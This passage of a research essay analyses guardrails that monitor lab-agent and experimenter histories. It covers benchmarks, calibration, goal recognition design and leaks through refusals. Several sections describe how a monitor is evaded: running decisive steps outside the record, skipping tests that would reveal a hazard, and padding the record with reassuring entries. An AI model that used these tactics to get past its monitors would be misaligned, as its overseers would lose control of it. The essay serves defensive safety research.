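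SciTrace took 37–44% longer per project than SafeScientist, for example 189 seconds instead of 138. The lack of a false-positive rate is a larger problem, because all the tasks were high-risk and a system that rejected everything would have got a perfect rejection rate. In an informal check on 60 tasks, GPT-4o's safety scores also correlated less with human ratings in physics and materials science (about 0.62) than in biology and chemistry (about 0.81).

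### Tests closer to the laboratory

Other work is closer to laboratory practice but does not measure how much seeing history helps a monitor. *Labference* (2026) describes *LABSHIELD* (2026), a benchmark for robotic laboratory agents, as a test of hazard recognition and safe planning. The other laboratory benchmarks in *Labference*'s overview cover tasks such as handling instruments and completing workflows.

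*LabGuard* (2026) compares ways of turning written laboratory rules into automatic checks. It replays 100 scenarios against the checks, 70 unsafe and 30 safe. With 30 safe scenarios, one false alarm changes the false-positive rate by more than 3 percentage points, so a test of this size could not show whether a guardrail is accurate enough for routine use.

*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes an agent that works on one reaction system with one instrument in a real self-driving laboratory. The checks on the agent control which actions reach the instrument but do not assess whether the experiment is hazardous. The paper lists a single log of sample preparation, instrument use, agent choices and human interventions as future work. A monitor that reads history would need something like that log.

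### From short traces to experiments that take weeks

The gain in recall would probably carry over to laboratories at least partly, since it appeared with every model in the first study and at matched false-positive rates in the second. Its size there is much harder to predict.

The tests mainly measure how well a monitor recognises a harmful purpose. Pramod and colleagues built their harmful traces around harmful goals and showed the goal to the model that wrote the agent's messages, though removing the goal from 50 traces barely changed one monitor's results. In a laboratory, the danger may instead come from a by-product that an honest experimenter didn't expect. A quarter of the tasks in SciTrace's benchmark are supposed to involve unintended harm, but the main results don't report them separately. No test included anything like the worrying reading from step A, which changes the probability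 of a theory but isn't evidence about anyone's intentions.

A trace also contains every action and its result, whereas laboratory records may leave out a failed run or the 4 g of product on the shelf. The harmful traces in Pramod and colleagues' main set average about 30 messages, so it's unclear how well the same monitors would do with a history of 500 experiments.

A one-minute delay hardly matters before an experiment that takes three weeks, and a person has time to review an alarm, so Brown and colleagues' efforts to save milliseconds would be unnecessary. But a false refusal could waste weeks of work or spoil a sample, and false alarms, like small risks, add up over a program of experiments.

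The harm window could also be longer in a laboratory than in software, where harm often follows within seconds of the last action. A dangerous product can stay in a freezer for months after the laboratory has completed every step, and during that time the guardrail's operators may still be able to prevent the harm by having the product destroyed.

A better test would use records of completed laboratory programs, nearly all of them harmless, and have the same monitor score each proposal with and without the earlier entries.

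### Suspicion scores and probabilities

None of the three studies tests whether a monitor's score is a calibrated probability of harm. Some of Pramod and colleagues' monitors returned a probability, but the analysis converted it to the 1-to-10 scale and used it to rank traces. Brown and colleagues tuned thresholds on suspicion scores, and SciTrace's s is a weighted sum whose weights its designers chose.

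Recall at a fixed false-positive rate depends only on the order of the monitor's scores. If a monitor overestimated every small risk tenfold, its recall would stay the same, but a guardrail with a step threshold of 1 percentage point would start to refuse experiments that add only 0.1 points of risk.

The Brier score measures probabilities directly. It is the average squared difference between the estimated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for harm and 0 for no harm. As *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) sets out, it splits into three parts:

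Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty.

Calibration error is how far the estimates are from the actual frequencies of harm. Resolution is how much the actual frequency varies between cases with different estimates. Uncertainty depends only on how common harm is.

In the earlier example with one dangerous experimenter in 10,000, the single-proposal score of 0.00005 and the history-conditioned scores of 0.5 and 0 all have zero calibration error. But the history-conditioned scores have higher resolution, which halves the Brier score from 0.00005 to 0.000025. Measuring this difference would take a lot of data, because 200,000 proposals would lead to only about ten cases of harm.

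Existing guard models, which classify prompts and chatbot answers as safe or unsafe, are not well calibrated even on their own task. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that seven of them had average gaps of 9.5 to 25.8 percentage points between stated probability and actual frequency. Errors that large would make a threshold of 1 percentage point unreliable.

*ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) trained and tested a calibrated estimate, though for a much shorter series of events. Its guardrail reads the beginning of a chatbot's answer and estimates the probability that the finished answer will be unsafe. To get target probabilities, the researchers had the chatbot continue from the same point 16 times and counted how many of the completed answers a judge model classified as unsafe. For answers by the model Qwen3-8B on one dataset, the guardrail's Brier score against these targets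 was 0.014, compared with 0.115 for the best alternative.

Nobody can restart a real laboratory 16 times from the same point. A simulation could be restarted, but estimating a single 1% risk with a standard error of 0.2 percentage points would take about 2,500 runs, and the estimate would be only as accurate as the simulation.

The exploding bandit is still the closest thing to a test of a history-conditioned probability, because the simulation supplies the true probability of harm for every action. Bengio and colleagues did not include a guardrail that ignores the history, but one would be easy to add. It would estimate each action's probability of harm as the plain average over the 1,024 possible hidden lists, before any rewards come in.

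## Failures that remain when the history is read correctly

The guardrail can fail even if the log is accurate and covers everything the laboratory does under the guardrail, and the model reading it makes none of the errors described so far. Correctly read evidence may still be weak or arrive too late, and the experimenter has chosen much of it.

### Programs that begin alike

Many dangerous programs start with the same experiments as harmless ones. In *Goal Recognition Design*, Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014) proposed measuring the severity of this problem by worst-case distinctiveness, the largest number of steps somebody can take along a shortest route to one goal while the steps still fit a shortest route to another. Unlike the goal recognition described earlier, this measure requires no observations, so people can calculate it before anybody proposes an experiment.

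Their example is an airport hall with one entrance and two gates, one ahead to the left and one ahead to the right. A passenger can walk four steps straight ahead and still be on a shortest route to either gate, so the worst-case distinctiveness is 4.

Suppose the hazardous laboratory program consists of steps A, B and C, and a harmless one consists of steps A, B, D and E, each in the order listed.

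| Experiments so far | Fits the hazardous program | Fits the harmless program |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Yes | Yes |
| A, B | Yes | Yes |
| A, B, C | Yes | No |
| A, B, D | No | Yes |

The longest series of steps that fits both programs is A then B, so the worst-case distinctiveness is 2. The guardrail checks each proposal before the experiment, so it can still block step C, but by then the product of A and B exists.

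If the harmless program were A, B, C and E instead, the worst-case distinctiveness would be 3. A laboratory could then finish the hazardous program with a record that still fitted the harmless one. This is the worst possible result with two programs, because the measure can never exceed the length of the shorter program.

Until the programs diverge, each experiment has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the probability of a harmful purpose stays at the base rate. Even step C may be weak evidence, because the measure considers only the goals somebody has listed. Suppose that among laboratories that have completed A and B, one in 10,000 has a harmful purpose and proposes C, while one in 1,000 of the others proposes C for a reason nobody listed. The proposal then raises the probability of a harmful purpose to only 9%.

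The measure also assumes that people take the shortest route, that the outcome of each action is certain, and that the observer sees everything. Laboratories repeat failed runs and take detours, so the first two assumptions rarely hold. In *Goal Recognition Design for Non-Optimal Agents*, Keren et al. extended the measure to agents that take longer routes, intentionally or naively. Allowing longer routes adds possible plans for every goal, so the worst-case distinctiveness can rise but never fall.

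The best response is to change which steps are available. In the airport, a single barrier reduces the measure from 4 to 0 without lengthening the walk to either gate. Keren and colleagues wrote a program that looks for the smallest set of actions to remove without changing the length of the shortest plan for any goal. In tests on four types of planning problem, with a limit of 30 minutes each, it found an improvement for 9% to 47% of the problems, depending on the type.

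A guardrail can be designed more freely than an airport, because nobody needs the hazardous program to stay short. Suppose a variant of step A gives a product that works for step D but not for step C. If laboratories have to use the variant, the harmless program still takes four experiments, but the hazardous one becomes impossible. This burdens only harmless projects that need the original step A. If no such variant exists, the guardrail can still limit how much of the product of A and B a laboratory keeps, without knowing anyone's purpose.

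### Steps outside the record

A laboratory's log can be complete and still omit the decisive last step of a program, because that step happens somewhere else. The last step may also be something other than an experiment, such as a calculation that combines the laboratory's result with published data. In both cases the guardrail never receives a proposal for the last step, so it has to act on an earlier proposal.

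The earlier proposal comes with weaker evidence. Take the series of six experiments from before, each five times as likely in a harmful program as in a legitimate one, with a base rate of one in 10,000:

| Final steps outside the record | Last proposal the guardrail can refuse | Probability of a harmful purpose | Harmless experimenters per harmful one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Sixth | 61% | 0.6 |
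| One | Fifth | 24% | 3 |
| Two | Fourth | 6% | 16 |
| Three | Third | 1.2% | 80 |

The guardrail must refuse some number of harmless experimenters for every harmful one it stops. Each missing step multiplies that number by the step's likelihood ratio.

Shared early steps make this worse. If the laboratory can run step C elsewhere, the guardrail must stop the hazardous program by step B, which the harmless program also needs. *Goal Recognition Design with Nonobservable Actions*, a follow-up to the 2014 paper, redefines worst-case distinctiveness as the largest number of steps an agent can take before the observed part of its path reveals its goal. When step C is unobserved, that number rises from 2 to 3, which is every step of the hazardous program.

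The history is then almost no help. If one in 10,000 of the laboratories that propose step B will go on to run step C elsewhere, and C leads to harm half the time, step B scores 0.0001 × 0.5 = 0.005% for every laboratory. Step C had the same score in the earlier example when the proposal was judged alone, but there the history separated the dangerous experimenter from the other 9,999. Here it doesn't, so the guardrail has to allow step B for everyone or refuse it for everyone.

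*Goal Recognition Design with Nonobservable Actions* proposes placing sensors to make more of the path visible. For laboratories, this would mean bringing suppliers, shared facilities and contract laboratories under the same guardrail. Steps taken outside that coverage would still be hidden, and no sensor can detect a calculation on somebody's laptop.

Another reply is to allow step B on a condition. Suppose the laboratory has to use up the product on site under supervision, and this reduces the chance that a usable amount leaves the building from 100% to 2%. The risk from taking the product elsewhere then falls fiftyfold, whatever the laboratory's purpose. No equivalent condition exists for knowledge, so if the result itself is dangerous, either the guardrail has to decide before the experiment that would produce it, or the operators have to control who receives the result.

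### Hazards that no theory includes

New entries in the history change the weight of each candidate theory in the harm estimate, but a weighted average can't exceed the highest estimate being averaged. If every candidate theory puts the harm from step C at 0.1%, the estimate stays at 0.1% whether the history contains five experiments or 5,000. The more cautious rule, which takes the highest estimate from any credible theory, also returns 0.1%. Its guarantee doesn't apply here because the true theory has no prior weight.

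A strange result doesn't by itself improve the estimate of harm either. Suppose step A produces a reading that had a probability of 1% under every theory. Bayes' rule only compares the theories with one another, and the reading was equally unlikely under all of them, so their probabilities stay the same.

Bengio and colleagues assume in the July 2026 paper that each future event has the same causal mechanism as some earlier one, which excludes hazards with no precedent. They also define a standard of caution, under which a Predictor held to a level of 2%, for example, fails if it returns a probability below 1% when the posterior is above 2%. They show that the share of queries with such failures shrinks toward zero if training brings the Predictor ever closer to the posterior. But they warn that a Predictor with finite training may remain overconfident on rare queries, much as a well-established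 theory can fail when experiments reach untested conditions. Proposals for original research are probably among these rare queries. The standard also compares the Predictor only with the posterior, which is itself too low if no theory includes the hazard.

One reply is to add a catch-all theory that something nobody has thought of is going on. Suppose this theory has a prior of 1%, gives harm a probability of 5%, and gives each of ten possible readings a probability of 10%. Suppose also that the known theories give harm a probability of 0.1% and that the readings are independent.

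| Readings so far | Probability of the catch-all theory | Estimated harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1% | 0.15% |
| One that the known theories gave 1% | 9% | 0.55% |
| Two that the known theories gave 1% | 50% | 2.6% |
| Two that the known theories gave 50% | 0.04% | 0.10% |

With a step threshold of 1 percentage point, and practically no risk without the experiment, the guardrail would stop the laboratory after two strange readings. People could then look for an explanation and add it to the candidates. This approach is weak when the hazard has no effect on the readings. As the last row shows, a smooth series of experiments then makes the catch-all theory less probable, and the estimate falls. The catch-all theory's prior and its 5% probability of harm are also guesses, since nobody can collect data on hazards nobody has thought of.

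The other response is to limit the damage without identifying its cause. If harm grows with the quantity of material, a laboratory can first run a new step at a hundredth of the intended scale. It may then discover an unknown hazard while the harm is still small. This doesn't work for hazards that appear only above a certain scale or long after the experiment.

### Refusals that give information away

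A refusal can also reveal a dangerous combination of steps to the experimenter. Suppose a guardrail allows step C for other laboratories but refuses it to one that has completed step A. If that laboratory knows others are allowed to do step C, it can infer that something in its own history makes the step dangerous. This usefully warns an honest laboratory, but it may give somebody with a harmful purpose the knowledge they lacked. A guardrail that scores each proposal alone can't leak the combination in this way, because its decisions don't depend on the laboratory's history.

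Database researchers have studied a very similar problem. Some databases answer questions about totals and maximums while keeping individual values secret. A program called an auditor denies any query whose answer, combined with earlier answers, would reveal a secret value.

Shmatikov's lecture slides *Query Auditing* give an example from the computer scientist Kobbi Nissim. A user asks for the sum of three secret numbers and gets 15. The user then asks for the largest of the three, and the auditor denies the query. If the largest were more than 5, the answer would not show which of the three it was, so the auditor would have given it. The user can therefore infer from the denial that the largest number is exactly 5, which means that all three are 5.

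In a second example, the secret numbers lie between 0 and 100, and the auditor has to stop the user from learning any of them to within 1. The user asks for the sum of the first two numbers, and the auditor denies the query. The user can infer from the denial that both numbers are close to 0 or both are close to 100. The auditor then answers that the second and third numbers add up to 50. The second number therefore can't be close to 100, so the user now knows all three to within 1. The auditor failed partly because it left its own denial out of the history.

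In 2005, Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim proposed a remedy called simulatable auditing. The auditor decides whether to answer a new query from that query and the past queries and answers, without looking at the new query's true answer. The user could make the same calculation, so a denial provides no new information. In the first example, a simulatable auditor checks whether any three numbers that add up to 15 would make the answer revealing. Three fives would, so it always denies the query. The drawback is that it does so even when the numbers are 2, 6 and 7 and the answer would have been harmless.

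A guardrail has to keep secret which combinations of experiments are dangerous. A simulatable guardrail would decide only from published knowledge and the experimenter's own history. If the danger of combining A and C is already in the literature, this restriction causes no extra refusals. Otherwise, the guardrail has to refuse every combination that could be dangerous given what the experimenter knows.

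Suppose that 200 combinations look equally suspicious to somebody with only published knowledge, and that one of them is dangerous. The guardrail could refuse that one alone, or hide it in a larger group:

| Combinations refused | Needless refusals | Chance that a given refused combination is the dangerous one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 20 | 19 | 5% |
| 200 | 199 | 0.5% |

Only the last row is simulatable. The experimenter already knew that each combination had a 0.5% chance of being the dangerous one, so they learn nothing from a refusal. Blocking 199 harmless lines of research to conceal one hazard would be hard to justify unless the harm were extreme. A guardrail's mistaken refusals also partly conceal the hazard. If it refuses the dangerous combination and 1% of the harmless ones, it refuses about three in total, and each of those has about a one-in-three chance of being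 the dangerous one.

The auditor in *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* instead works out everything that each denial has revealed and accounts for it in every later query. A guardrail could similarly add whatever the laboratory can infer from a refusal to the laboratory's state, and use that state to score later proposals. This requires no needless refusals, but the laboratory still learns from the refusal, which matters most if it could run step C elsewhere.

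The guardrail could also count what a refusal reveals as a harm of refusing, since an informative refusal may not be as safe as the step rule assumes. A reasonable compromise would be to explain refusals fully when the hazard is public and refer other cases to a human reviewer. The reviewer could suggest a safer design without naming the combination, though the suggestion would also reveal some information.

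### Evidence chosen by the experimenter

The experimenter chooses which experiments to run, in what order, and what purpose to state, so the record can be misleading even if every entry is accurate.

For theories about how the world works, the laboratory can't expect to lower a Bayesian's estimate by choosing among tests, because the estimate is a martingale whichever test the laboratory picks. The exception is when the laboratory already knows how the tests will turn out, for instance from a run outside the record.

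A laboratory can keep the estimated harm from rising by never running the test that could reveal a hazard. If it skips the measurement from step A, the estimated harm of step B stays at 0.7%, below a threshold of 1 percentage point. The guardrail's best response is to require the measurement before allowing step B, although a single measurement would miss a real hazard half the time.

Evidence about purpose is more vulnerable. Suppose that a certain reassuring kind of entry has a 50% chance of appearing in a legitimate program and a 10% chance in a harmful one. Four such entries, if they are independent, divide the odds of a harmful purpose by 5⁴ = 625. But the 10% comes from people who didn't know how a guardrail would judge them. If half of the experimenters with a harmful purpose do know, and produce such entries as often as legitimate experimenters do, the likelihood ratio for all four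 entries together is

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (1/625) ≈ 0.5.

The odds fall by half instead of by a factor of 625, and a hundred more reassuring entries would hardly lower them further. In general, such entries can reduce the odds by at most a factor of one divided by the share of harmful experimenters who adapt. If 10% of them adapt, the odds can fall at most tenfold.

This suggests limiting how much anything the experimenter can freely choose, including the stated purpose, can lower a guardrail's estimate of harm. The guardrail should rely more on evidence that a harmful program of experiments can't avoid producing. In the original example with steps A, B and C, the 50% risk from step C depends on the products of A and B, so harmless experiments elsewhere in the record don't change it, however many there are.

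A Bayesian estimate can in principle allow for an experimenter who shapes the record. The theories in the 2024 paper by Bengio and colleagues also cover how an agent chooses its actions, so they could include theories in which the experimenter adapts to the guardrail, as in the calculation above. The difficulty is estimating how common such experimenters are, especially since they would probably become more common as people learned how the guardrail works.

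LawZero's safety theorem does not cover adversarial queries or deliberate misuse, and the July 2026 paper leaves structural defences against such queries to future work. The theorem also excludes attacks that select the training data so that even a perfect posterior would lead to harm. Bengio and colleagues believe such an attack would be difficult, particularly once claims and observations are separate, and very unlikely to happen by accident. Their argument concerns an enormous dataset from many sources, so it is much less reassuring about an experimenter's history, where a single party with an interest in the verdict chose most of the entries.
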